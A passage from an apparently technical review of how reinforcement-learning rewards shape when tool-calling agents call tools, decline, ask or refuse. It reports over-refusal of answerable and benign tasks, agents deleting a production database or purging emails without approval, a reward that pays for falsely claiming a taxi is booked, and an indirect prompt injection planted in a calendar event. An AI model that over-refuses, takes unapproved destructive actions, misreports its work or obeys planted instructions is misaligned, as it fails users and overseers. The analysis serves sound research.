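where *c* is the maximum number of calls, 4 in the search experiments. With GRPO, OTC records *n*, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question so far. If *n* is zero, the formula above applies. Otherwise the multiplier simplifies to

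sin(*mπ* / (*m* + *n*))

which equals 1 when *m* = *n*. A question that the model has only ever answered with a search thus carries no charge for the first search.

The table compares what a correct answer earns under the charges described so far.

| Calls made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Yang and colleagues, if every call is unnecessary | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |
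| Wang and colleagues, PPO | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, GRPO with *n* = 1 | – | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Because the penalty is multiplicative, it is smaller where the model is weak. Under the PPO formula, a single call is worth making when 0.87 × *P*₁ exceeds *P*₀, where *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the model's chances of success with and without the call. If the model has a 0.9 chance without the call, no call is worth making. If it has a 0.1 chance, a call that raises the chance to 0.12 is enough.

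Wang and colleagues compared OTC with Search-R1, which trains a model to search by rewarding correct answers. The table shows the change from Search-R1 to OTC on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining facts from two articles.

| Model and method | Natural Questions accuracy | Calls | HotpotQA accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.7 → 1.0 | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.7 → 1.0 |
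| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.4 → 1.0 | 31.2% → 36.5% | 1.8 → 1.4 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.3 → 1.0 | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.7 → 1.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% → 44.4% | 1.7 → 1.0 | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.1 → 1.0 |

Three of the four models kept or improved their accuracy with far fewer searches. The reward may not fully explain this, because Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to make every search count and to answer directly when it needed no further knowledge.

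The prompt was unchanged in the mathematics and code experiments, so they are a better test of the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.1 tool calls to 0.7 on AIME 2024 with accuracy unchanged at 36.7%, and from 2.1 to 0.8 on AIME 2025, where accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model roughly halved its calls, and its accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0% on both tests. Each test has 30 problems, so each drop in accuracy amounts to one problem.

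The 3B model trained with PPO is the exception among the search results. It seems to have learned to search once regardless of the question, averaging 1.01 searches on Natural Questions, 1.03 on HotpotQA and 1.05 on MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions combine several facts. Its accuracy fell on all three. The 7B model under the same formula searched more on the harder set, averaging 1.04 searches on Natural Questions and 1.94 on MuSiQue, where its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 15.2%.

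Stable averages can also hide losses on individual questions. On Natural Questions, the 7B PPO model got 6.5% of questions right that Search-R1 had got wrong, and 6.9% wrong that Search-R1 had got right. Any retraining would change some answers in both directions, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how many.

Another result shows why any single run should be interpreted cautiously. In theory, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, apart from the effect of any KL penalty. But when Wang and colleagues doubled the rewards for their 7B PPO model, searches on Natural Questions rose from 1.04 to 1.57 and accuracy fell from 44.6% to 35.4%. They suggest that larger swings in reward from a single call made the behaviour harder to learn.

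### A call budget for longer tasks

Tasks with many steps need many calls, and an agent may have good reason to gather information before it acts. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20 simulated services, including banking, calendars and travel booking, whose records change as the agent works. Part of the reward increases with each step of a reference solution that the agent completes. Extra calls can raise this part but never lower it, since each one is another chance to match a step.

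They counter this with a budget. If the reference solution has *n* calls, the budget *B* is *n* plus half of *n*, rounded up. An agent that stays within it pays nothing. Beyond it, the charge is

0.5 × (calls made − *B*) / *B*

and this enters the total reward with a weight of 0.15. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. A seventh call costs 0.5 × 1/6, or 0.083, which comes to 0.0125 after weighting. Completing one of the four steps is worth 0.125, so an extra call that finds a missing step earns ten times what it costs.

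Another part of the reward also discourages extra calls, and more strongly. It pays for the share of calls whose tool names appear in the reference solution, with a weight of 0.2. If the agent makes the four right calls and adds a fifth to an unrelated tool, that share falls from 1 to 0.8 and the reward drops by 0.04, although the agent is still within its budget. (For requests that no tool can satisfy, a separate term pays for making no call.)

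Abdelaziz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B several times, changing one part of the reward each time. They tested the resulting models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service conversations, and on T-Eval, which scores separate skills such as planning and choosing tools.

| Reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
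| No charge for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget equal to the reference solution | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No payment for matching tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |

Training with a no-slack budget gave lower scores than training with no penalty on two of the three tests. This fits the idea that a tight budget deters useful exploration, but the paper gives no call counts, so it doesn't show that the agent stopped looking things up. Changing the model that generated the training conversations, while keeping the same reward, lowered the BFCL score by 6.4 points, nearly as much as the 6.6 points lost by removing the slack. Abdelaziz and colleagues describe the 6.4-point drop as within noise, so it is hard to treat the 6.6-point drop as a firm result.

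### Charging mainly on easy questions

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) object to uniform penalties, using OTC as their example. Only a few attempts at a hard question succeed, and those may need several tool calls. A large penalty would then weaken the training signal from the attempts that could teach the model to solve such questions. They also note that ordinary training produces few attempts without tools, so it gives little evidence of whether a question needs a tool.

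Their method, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), makes 16 attempts at each question and forces at least two to proceed without tools, by forbidding calls in the prompt and blocking any that the model tries to make. The difficulty *d* of a question is the share of attempts that fail. The reward *R* for an attempt with *c* calls becomes

[*d* + (1 − *d*) × *ε*] × *R*, where *ε* = exp(−*β*(*c* − *c*ₘᵢₙ))

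Here *c*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question, and *β* sets how quickly the reward shrinks with surplus calls. Attempts without calls are not penalized. An attempt with enough surplus calls to lower *ε* to 0.5 keeps 56% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts are correct, and 94% if only two are.

At 7 billion parameters, EAPO averaged 2.08 calls on four sets of search questions, compared with 2.87 for plain GRPO. Its mean F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was also higher (51.6 against 46.8). On five sets of mathematics problems, EAPO was more accurate (63.5% against 60.2%) but did not make fewer calls (0.99 against 0.96). At 3 billion parameters, EAPO reduced calls and raised scores on both kinds of task.

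These comparisons don't isolate the shaped reward. EAPO also includes the forced attempts without tools and changes how much weight training gives to individual tokens, so the gain in accuracy could come from either. The main comparison leaves out OTC, the method that Chen and colleagues criticise.

Their objection applies only partly to OTC. Its GRPO version already adjusts to the question through *n*, much as EAPO does through *c*ₘᵢₙ. GRPO's reward scaling also helps protect rare successes. If one attempt in a group succeeds and all the others score 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt the same advantage whether its reward is 1 or 0.5. The objection applies more to subtracted penalties, which can push the reward for a rare success below that for a failure. Under the reward in *Spurious Tool Use*, this happens at the third call judged unnecessary.

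OTC's PPO version applies one formula to every question, and its results are mixed. The 3B model lost accuracy, as Chen and colleagues would predict, while the 7B model held its accuracy with less than a third of the searches on Natural Questions. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, the 7B model's score dropped on AIME 2024 but the 32B model's did not, which also suggests that a uniform penalty is riskier for a weaker model. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a rule, but they count against the claim that uniform penalties generally suppress useful calls.

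EAPO's selective penalty also has a weakness on easy questions, where it is meant to be largest. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B answered 90.2% of problems correctly without tools before training. After EAPO, it scored 92.0% but still made 1.01 calls per problem. The same model trained with the uniform penalty of 0.05 scored 92.4% with 0.3 calls per problem.

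## Rewards for declining when no tool fits

Penalties for unnecessary calls are meant for cases where the agent can succeed with fewer calls. Sometimes it can't succeed at all, because no available tool suits the request or because the user has left out a detail the tool needs. An agent trained to call tools may call one anyway. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent should ask which one, but a baseline model assumed Apple, looked up the ticker symbol and added the stock. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added that too and left Apple on the list.

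### Partial credit for a hopeless call

Partial credit for nearly right calls can encourage this. Abdelaziz and colleagues check whether each call names an existing tool, includes the required parameters with the right types, and runs without an error. Each check is worth a third of a point, and the average score over all calls has a weight of 0.5 in the reward.

Suppose a user asks the calendar assistant to book a taxi to the 3 pm meeting. The assistant can't book taxis, but it can create a calendar event called "taxi", and that call passes all three checks. The middle column below shows what each response would earn from this credit alone, if a response without calls scores zero. The last column shows the rule that Abdelaziz and colleagues actually apply to requests for which no tool should be called.

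| Response to the taxi request | Weighted partial credit | Reward under the 1-or-0 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Creates an event called "taxi" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Makes the same call, but the calendar returns an error | 0.33 | 0 |
| Calls the event tool without a required parameter | 0.17 | 0 |
| Makes no call and says it can't book taxis | 0 | 1 |
| Makes no call and says the taxi is booked | 0 | 1 |

With partial credit alone, even a malformed call scores higher than an honest reply. If the model creates the event in three attempts out of a group of four and admits in the other that it can't book taxis, GRPO gives the three calls an advantage of +0.58 each and the honest reply −1.73. In the action threshold, partial credit replaces the penalty for a bad call with a reward, so declining can be the better choice only if it earns more than that reward.

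This arithmetic shows which behaviour a reward favours, but a model does not always learn that behaviour. When Qian and colleagues removed partial credit from the ToolRL reward, their smallest model became worse rather than better at declining to call unsuitable tools.

### Scoring the number of calls

On requests where the model should not call a tool, the 1-or-0 rule replaces the whole reward, giving 1 if the model makes no calls and 0 if it makes any. GRPO compares attempts only at the same prompt, so this reward doesn't directly encourage declining on tasks that need tools. On those tasks, an attempt with no calls still scores below one with good calls. The model does have to learn to tell the two kinds of request apart.

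The rule counts calls and ignores the reply, so a false claim that the taxi is booked earns the same reward as the truth (last row of the table).

Abdelaziz and colleagues used the abstention rule on 1,122 of their 13,517 training examples, about 8%. Another 1,500 taught the model to ask for clarification after the training software had hidden some of the tools. On BFCL's multi-turn conversations with a missing function, Qwen3-4B rose from 14.0% to 29.0% after training, while Qwen3-8B rose only from 31.5% to 32.0%. These gains come from the whole training programme, and the abstention rule's share is unknown because the ablations removed or altered other parts of the reward but kept that rule. Abdelaziz and colleagues also did not measure how often the trained models declined requests that a tool could have handled.

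A reward can also penalise the two directions of error separately. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, train models to recover from a failed call by writing a short diagnosis and then a corrected call. Their reward compares the number of calls the model makes, *m*, with the number in the reference answer, *n*, and applies one of three penalties:

- a missing-call penalty of 1 if the reference has calls and the model makes none
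- an extra-call penalty of 1 if the model makes calls and the reference has none
- a miscount penalty of |*n* − *m*| / max(*n*, *m*) if both have calls but the numbers differ

Each penalty has its own adjustable strength, and together the penalties reduce the score for the rest of the response. If the reference has two calls, the penalty before adjustment is 1 for making no calls, 0.5 for making one, and 0.33 for making three, so one missing call is penalized more than one extra call.

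The extra-call penalty addresses the taxi problem in principle, and a developer could make it as large as needed. But every reference answer in the training data contains at least one call, so training never includes a case where the right response is to call no tool. In practice, training penalises only missing calls and the wrong number of calls. For very low scores, the reward falls back on the overall similarity between the model's text and the reference. A wrong call will usually resemble a reference call more than an admission that no tool fits would, so the fallback probably favours calling too.

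The results are consistent with that gap, though they don't prove that it had an effect. Su and colleagues report gains of 4.5 to 7 percentage points for three models on BFCL's basic multi-turn conversations, averaged over three runs, but gains of 0.5, 2 and 0.5 points on conversations with a missing function. They attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of choosing the right function. Their ablation on BFCL changes the training algorithm, not the penalties.

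### Rewarding the right kind of decision

Counting tool calls can't distinguish a useful question from an invented answer, since neither involves a call. The When2Call test can. For each request, a model can answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information or say that it can't help with the tools it has. The calendar assistant should answer directly when asked what "RSVP" means, call `list_events` when asked about today's appointments, ask for the time if the user wants a new event but gives none, and say that it can't book a taxi.

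Zhou and colleagues' method, TRUST, rewards the model according to which of these four choices it makes. The correct choice earns 3 points. They pair answering with calling a tool, and asking with admitting inability. A wrong choice earns 2 points if it is in the same pair as the correct one, and 1 point otherwise. On the taxi request, admitting inability therefore earns 3 points, asking a question earns 2 and creating an event earns 1. The model can earn further points for correct formatting and for matching the reference response.

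The pairing works less well when a request does need a tool. A needless question then earns 1 point and an invented answer earns 2, even though Zhou and colleagues define the invented answer as a tool-calling failure.

TRUST also multiplies the decision score by a weight *c*, which depends on how confident the model is in its right and wrong decisions. It measures confidence by perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to its own text. The weight is

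*c* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* / 0.1))

where *m* is the average perplexity of the wrong decisions in a group minus that of the right ones. If the model is equally confident in both, *c* is 0.5. If the wrong decisions have a perplexity 0.1 higher, *c* rises to 0.73.

Zhou and colleagues added this weight because the model became confident in its mistakes when trained on the decisions with ordinary GRPO. The overlap between the perplexities of right and wrong decisions rose from 34.5% before training to 70.2% after. With the weight, the overlap was 35.3%.

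The main score on When2Call is normalised accuracy, which reflects how often the model makes the right decision. Two error rates, tool hallucination and false direct answers, track calls that the request doesn't support, such as the taxi event, and answers given when the model should have called a tool. Accuracy and tool hallucination can't both be shares of all the test questions, because Qwen3-235B scored 42% on the first and 83% on the second. Zhou and colleagues add the two error rates to get an overall hallucination score, but the sum is hard to interpret.

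They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on When2Call's training questions and removed one part of the reward at a time.

| Training | Normalised accuracy | Tool hallucination | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| Full TRUST reward | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% |
| Confidence weight fixed at 1 | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| No points for matching the reference response | 79.0% | 38.4% | 2.6% |
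| No points for format | 75.9% | 24.0% | 1.9% |

Fixing the confidence weight at 1 cut normalised accuracy from 80.83% to 72.46%, the largest drop of the three ablations. That run still used the decision score at full strength, and the other two didn't remove it either, so the ablations don't show how much the score contributes by itself. The run's results are identical to those Zhou and colleagues report for plain GRPO, which suggests that both sets come from the same model.

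Without the confidence weight, the model made fewer unsupported calls but gave many more direct answers where it needed a tool. This simpler reward did better than full TRUST on the failure in the taxi example.

The model trained with the simpler reward did much worse at finishing tasks. On ToolSandbox, a test of longer conversations with tools, its score fell from 52.9 before training to 39.4, and on BFCL's multi-turn tasks it fell from 52.0% to 22.8%. With the full TRUST reward, the scores were 56.4 and 49.6%. The simpler reward gave the best result only on ToolSandbox scenarios with insufficient information, where holding back is correct, scoring 96.0 compared with 94.4 for TRUST and 90.8 before training. Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as conservative. The two trained models differ only in the confidence weight, so the comparison is controlled evidence that changing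 a decision reward can affect over-caution, although the paper reports only one score per model on each test.

It is less clear how the weight produces this effect. Under the published formula, all attempts at a prompt share the same *c*. If they differ only in their decisions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels *c*. The weight can therefore affect training only by changing how much the decision counts relative to the format and the response.

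Zhou and colleagues also applied the reward to whole conversations. A larger model labelled the right decision at up to two important turns in each conversation, and TRUST added its reward at those turns to a checklist reward for completing the task. With the checklist reward alone, an 8-billion-parameter model had a tool hallucination rate of 75.4% on When2Call. Adding the TRUST reward lowered this to 49.9% and raised the overall ToolSandbox score from 61.2 to 68.3, so better decisions about when not to call a tool did not reduce task completion here. The gain may come partly from the data, because Zhou and colleagues selected conversations with a better balance of the four decisions.

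### When declining pays too well

A reward for declining can also teach a model to give up on questions it could answer. Two studies measured this in question answering without tool calls. Both use the word "refusal" for abstention.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question asks for the value of *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. On unanswerable questions, the model gets 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing, but nothing for answering. On answerable questions, it gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses *k* points for saying "I don't know".

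The size of *k* determines how sure the model should be that a question is unanswerable before it declines. Let *u* be the probability that the question is unanswerable and *p* the chance of a right answer if it is answerable. Assuming that the model always explains correctly what is missing, declining has the higher expected reward when

*u* > (*p* + *k*) / (1 + *p* + *k*)

With *p* = 0.6, the model should decline once *u* exceeds 0.38 if there is no penalty, 0.52 if the penalty *k* is 0.5, and 0.62 if *k* is 1. A larger penalty should therefore reduce both needless and justified refusals. Liang and colleagues trained a model at each of these three penalty levels.

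| Reward for declining an answerable question | Accuracy on answerable questions | False refusals (answerable questions declined) | Correct refusals (unanswerable questions declined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The first step, from 0 to −0.5, fits the calculation. The model declined fewer questions of both kinds, and its accuracy rose by 11 points. The second step doesn't fit, because correct refusals rose by about 4 points when they should have fallen. With only one figure per setting, that rise could be chance, or the model may have become better at telling the two kinds of question apart, which the calculation doesn't cover.

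Liang and colleagues conclude that their final model, with a reward of −1, preserves performance on answerable questions, since its accuracy is above the original model's 48.8%. In another run, they left unanswerable questions out of training. Accuracy reached 67.5% and false refusals fell to 0.5%, but the model declined only 4.4% of unanswerable questions. Compared with that run, learning to decline lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

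The result may not carry over to tool-calling agents, and Liang and colleagues say it is unclear whether it does. In their setting, a wrong answer earns 0, which is more than declining an answerable question earns. An agent trained on the same payoffs would earn more for a bad call than for a needless "I don't know", even if the call deleted something.

The other study is a little closer to tool use, because its models answer from documents of the kind a search tool would return. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer when the documents contain enough evidence and to output a fixed "no result" marker when they don't. A correct response earns a bonus and an incorrect one loses the same amount, which rises from 3 to 7 during training.

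This reward favours declining when a model answers poorly. The model earns the bonus for declining whenever the evidence is missing, but it earns a reward for answering only if the evidence is there and the answer is right. Declining is the better choice when *u* > *p* / (1 + *p*), the same rule as in *Abstain-R1* with no penalty. A model that answers half of the answerable questions correctly should decline once the chance that the evidence is missing exceeds one in three.

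To counter this, Rajapakse and de Rijke added a relevance reward. A separate ranking model scores how relevant the model's reasoning is to the question, and the reward is that score minus the score of the most relevant single document. Reasoning that combines several documents can therefore earn more than reasoning that repeats one. The results below are averages over four sets of questions. Distractors are irrelevant documents mixed in with the useful ones.

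| Training | Correct refusals | Accuracy on answerable questions | False refusals | False refusals with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 43.1% | 9.9% | 17.0% |
| Without the relevance reward | 94.6% | 48.5% | 35.9% | 46.9% |
| With the relevance reward | 90.3% | 54.4% | 28.2% | 36.3% |

Both trained models answered more questions correctly than the original model but also declined about three times as many answerable ones, which a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed. The relevance reward reduced false refusals by about 8 points and raised accuracy by about 6, but it also reduced correct refusals by 4 points. Rajapakse and de Rijke consider the remaining caution acceptable in fields such as medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm than no answer.

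The averages also hide a large difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. All the training questions came from BeerQA. On BeerQA test questions without distractors, false refusals rose from 7.5% to 11.4% without the relevance reward and to 8.8% with it. On StrategyQA, where answers often depend on steps that the documents don't spell out, they rose from 9.2% to 64.2% without the reward and to 54.6% with it. With distractors, the model trained without the relevance reward declined 92.1% of StrategyQA's answerable questions.

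### No reward for stopping

A developer can avoid rewarding premature stopping by giving no reward for stopping at all. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *BENCH2ROBUST* when they trained customer-service agents to cope with tools that fail. In some training tasks, the agent can succeed by retrying a failed call. In others, the software blocks one tool and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In a third group, the software blocks every route to the goal, so the agent should stop and pass the problem to someone else.

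A completed task earns up to 1 point, with deductions for attempts longer than 12 steps. An unfinished task earns up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions the agent matched, so matching two of four earns 0.15. Making the same call four times reduces the reward to zero, which at least discourages an agent from continually retrying a tool that doesn't work.

Without partial credit, 38% of the training tasks gave every attempt the same reward and so provided no training signal. But partial credit is also the only reward available on a task that the agent can't complete. An agent that recognises the problem at once and stops earns nothing, while one that first makes some of the expected calls may earn something.

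Chen and colleagues left out a reward for correct stopping because it could teach agents to stop too early. They attribute any guidance on when to stop to written instructions in the prompt and practice on the impossible tasks, and do not claim that their reward taught it. Their main test contains only tasks the agent can complete, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly.

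They do claim that training improved recovery from tool failures. With failures switched on, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 20.1% of 402 retail tasks unseen in training before it was trained and 26.4% afterward. With reliable tools, it completed about 64% both before and after training, so the training did not noticeably reduce ordinary task completion. Giving the untrained model a prompt with recovery instructions, a list of alternative tools and statistics on past failures helped more, raising completion under failures to 36.9%. With both the training and the prompt, the model reached 40.8%.

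## Rewards and penalties for unsafe tool calls

A tool call can run without an error and still be one the agent should not have made. For example, a calendar assistant could delete a whole weekly series when the user wants to cancel one meeting. Developers therefore add reward terms for the safety of calls. These terms target different failures, and training against one failure can make another worse.

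### Harmful requests, planted instructions and damaging steps

A user might ask the agent to cancel a rival's job interviews on a shared calendar. The request itself is harmful, so the agent should refuse it.

In another case, the user wants a summary of today's events, but an outsider has planted an instruction in one event's description telling the agent to email the attendee list to an unknown address. This attack is an indirect prompt injection. The agent should ignore the instruction and write the summary; refusing the whole request would also be a failure. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which trains agents with separate rewards for usefulness and security, notes that avoiding tools may stop such an attack but may also prevent the agent from completing the user's task.

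When the agent deletes the weekly series, neither the request nor the tools are deceptive. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a failure of authorisation, not capability, because the agent can complete the task and still do damage through a step the user never approved. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists reported cases, including a Replit agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze and an OpenClaw agent that purged a user's emails. The user attributed the purge to the agent losing her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. Rewarding an agent for asking for approval may not prevent such a lapse.

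Training a model to write refusals doesn't reliably prevent harmful calls. In tests of open-weight models, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (*Before Retrieval Begins*, 2026) found that 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal. Plain-text refusal training reduced harmful calls in models that kept using tools on benign requests. But *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found many unsafe calls on requests that the same models had refused in chat, so a safety reward needs to score the calls themselves.

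### Execute, refuse or ask for approval

Sha and colleagues use one scheme for all three failures. They had a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs, then filtered them and balanced the numbers of benign, malicious and sensitive cases. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it has the right structure and shows the behaviour that the label requires, and 0 otherwise.

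| Situation | Behaviour that earns 1 |
|---|---|
| Benign request | At least one well-formed tool call and no request for approval |
| Malicious request | No tool call, and a reply that a trained classifier recognises as a refusal |
| Sensitive request | A request for approval, followed by the call if the answer is yes and no call if it is no |
| Malicious tool output | The same as for a sensitive request, with a warning to the user |

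Sha and colleagues added the classifier because a model could still try to use tools without the usual call format.

This reward is symmetric, because an unapproved deletion and a needless question both earn 0. If the agent can carry out each behaviour perfectly, its expected reward for executing, asking or refusing equals the probability that the request is benign, sensitive or malicious, respectively, so the best policy is to choose the action that matches the most likely label. For example, an agent that puts the chance of a benign request at 51% and of a malicious one at 49% should execute. With a penalty of λ = 4 for a bad call, the threshold for executing would be 80%.

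The mix of training cases also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose a certain wording is three times as common in sensitive requests as in benign ones. If training contains equal numbers of both, a request with that wording has a 75% chance of being sensitive, and the agent should ask. If only 5% of real requests are sensitive, the chance is about 14%, and asking is usually unnecessary.

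On benign requests, the published rule checks whether a call is well formed but not whether it is the right one, so deleting the wrong appointment would earn a reward of 1. The rule also allows direct calls to sensitive tools on these requests, although the paper's introduction requires approval for such tools.

When the agent asks for approval during training, the environment answers yes or no at random, which teaches the agent to follow the answer. But taken literally, the reward formula gives the agent 1 for carrying out an action planted in malicious tool output if the simulated user says yes, so the defence depends on the user reading the warning.

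Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model, first on user requests alone and then on requests and tool outputs together. On their own tests of malicious and sensitive requests, the models scored between 0 and 5.6 out of 100 before training and between 86.2 and 99.9 after. The table gives results on public tests and on their own set of benign tasks. They call the public request test Agent SafetyBench but cite the similarly named Agent Security Bench. InjecAgent tests resistance to planted instructions, and BFCL-Live contains more function-calling tasks.

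| Model and training | Request test (higher is safer) | InjecAgent (lower is safer) | BFCL | BFCL-Live | Own benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 15.3 | 36.8 | 95.3 | 75.2 | 56.0 |
| 7B, requests | 69.9 | 26.7 | 84.3 | 54.7 | 97.0 |
| 7B, requests and tools | 50.1 | 28.3 | 91.3 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
| 14B, none | 31.9 | 12.4 | 95.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| 14B, requests | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 32.2 | 92.5 |
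| 14B, requests and tools | 43.5 | 3.0 | 67.3 | 42.2 | 94.6 |

The 14B results show that mishandling risky requests and following planted instructions are separate failures. Training on requests alone made the model much better at handling risky requests but about four times as vulnerable to planted instructions. Adding tool outputs to the training reduced that vulnerability to 3.0, but the model lost most of its gain on risky requests.

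The scoring makes the safety gains hard to interpret. Many prompts in the request test are sensitive, not malicious, so Sha and colleagues count asking for approval as recognizing the threat. They score InjecAgent the same way. An agent that asked for approval before every call would get a perfect score on both tests.

BFCL partly tests that, and the results are worse than the paper's summary suggests. The 14B model lost 28 points on BFCL and 33 on BFCL-Live. Sha and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their models preserve strong utility, citing the 7B model's fall from 95.3 to 91.3. The models may have asked for approval where BFCL expected a call, or they may have made more wrong calls, which the reward on benign requests didn't discourage. Sha and colleagues don't break down the errors. They also didn't train a model without the rule that a needless approval request earns nothing, so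 the effect of that rule is unknown.

### Refusal as one of the tools

In MOSAIC, which Agarwal and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research, the agent refuses by calling a function that takes a written reason and ends the attempt. An optional safety check before each action covers issues such as harm, permission changes and whether the action can be undone. They trained the agent on about 2,000 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, some harmful, some benign, and some with both a safe and an unsafe way to proceed.

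Another language model, GPT-4o, acts as the judge. It reads two complete attempts at the same task and says which is better or that they are equal. Each attempt in a group of four meets the other three and earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The whole reward is

*R* = *r*_align + *r*_fmt − *p*_len

where *r*_align is the sum of those points, from 0 to 3, and *r*_fmt gives up to 2 points for correct formatting. The length penalty *p*_len is zero for a turn of up to 400 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 at 800 tokens.

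Comparing attempts in pairs is meant to capture how early an agent stops. One agent may refuse a planted instruction at once, while another follows it, opens a sensitive page and gives up only when it has to enter a password. A judge that scores each attempt separately could rate them alike, because neither finishes the harmful action.

The judge's instructions largely determine how cautious the agent should be. On a harmful task, the agent must refuse immediately, without attempting a safe version. On a benign task, it must not refuse, even if its tools fail. In borderline cases, the judge should prefer helpful completion.

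A refusal can still gain from this scoring, as one training example shows. A user asked for a summary of recent research on sound-frequency therapy. The attempt that found and read a research file earned 2.5 points, a refusal earned 2, and two answers from memory earned 1 and 0.5. If all four had the same format and length scores, GRPO would give the refusal an advantage of +0.63. Training would make the model more likely to refuse this legitimate question because the refusal beat two weak answers. The points always average 1.5 in a group of four, so a refusal only needs to score better than most of the other attempts.

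### The same reward from different starting points

Agarwal and colleagues trained three models with the same settings. The table shows each measure before and after training. The refusal rates come from AgentHarm, and the last three rows come from Agent Security Bench.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
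| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Attacks in the user's prompt that succeed | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Attacks in tool output that succeed | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |
| Benign tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

Phi-4 was the most cautious model before training and became less cautious. It refused far fewer benign tasks, but it also refused fewer harmful ones, and both kinds of attack succeeded against it more often. Its average harm score on AgentHarm rose from 0.06 to 0.09, while Qwen2.5's fell from 0.18 to 0.09. The reward seems to have made the three models more alike in how cautious they are. They refused between 74% and 94% of harmful tasks before training and between 87% and 89% afterwards.

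GRPO may explain this, because it changes how often a model refuses only by comparing the model's own responses to the same task. Phi-4 refuses 43% of benign tasks and 94% of harmful ones on AgentHarm. If every task of a given type has the same chance of a refusal, 86% of groups of four responses to benign tasks would contain both a refusal and an attempt to do the task, compared with only 22% for harmful tasks. Phi-4 would therefore get many chances to learn to refuse less on benign tasks and few to learn to refuse more on harmful ones. With Qwen2.5's refusal rates, 43% of groups for benign tasks and 70% for harmful tasks would contain both, so training would mostly push it towards refusing more. This calculation applies AgentHarm rates to a simplified training process, but it shows why the same reward can have different side effects on different models.

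The refusal rate also doesn't measure how much useful work an agent completes. Agarwal and colleagues report a separate score for the benign AgentHarm tasks that each agent attempted. If refused tasks count as zero, the average score rises from about 0.44 to 0.52 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.44 to 0.61 for Phi-4. For Qwen3 it falls from 0.57 to 0.54, because its extra refusals outweigh its better work on the tasks it attempts.

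Qwen3's completion rate on Agent Security Bench nearly doubled, but the safety check can't explain much of the increase. After training, Qwen3 used the check on only 0.1% of AgentHarm turns. Its average turn on benign AgentHarm tasks shrank from 1,172 tokens to 262, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute the higher completion rate to fewer unproductive reasoning loops. The length penalty may therefore have contributed more than the safety terms.

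To test the safety check and the pairwise judge, they trained Qwen2.5-7B again with one change at a time.

| Training | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Score on attempted benign tasks | Attacks in tool output that succeed | Benign tasks completed (Agent Security Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MOSAIC | 87% | 15% | 0.61 | 33% | 84% |
| No separate safety check | 59% | 7% | 0.42 | 24% | 94% |
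| Judge scores one attempt at a time | 79% | 10% | 0.54 | 44% | 89% |

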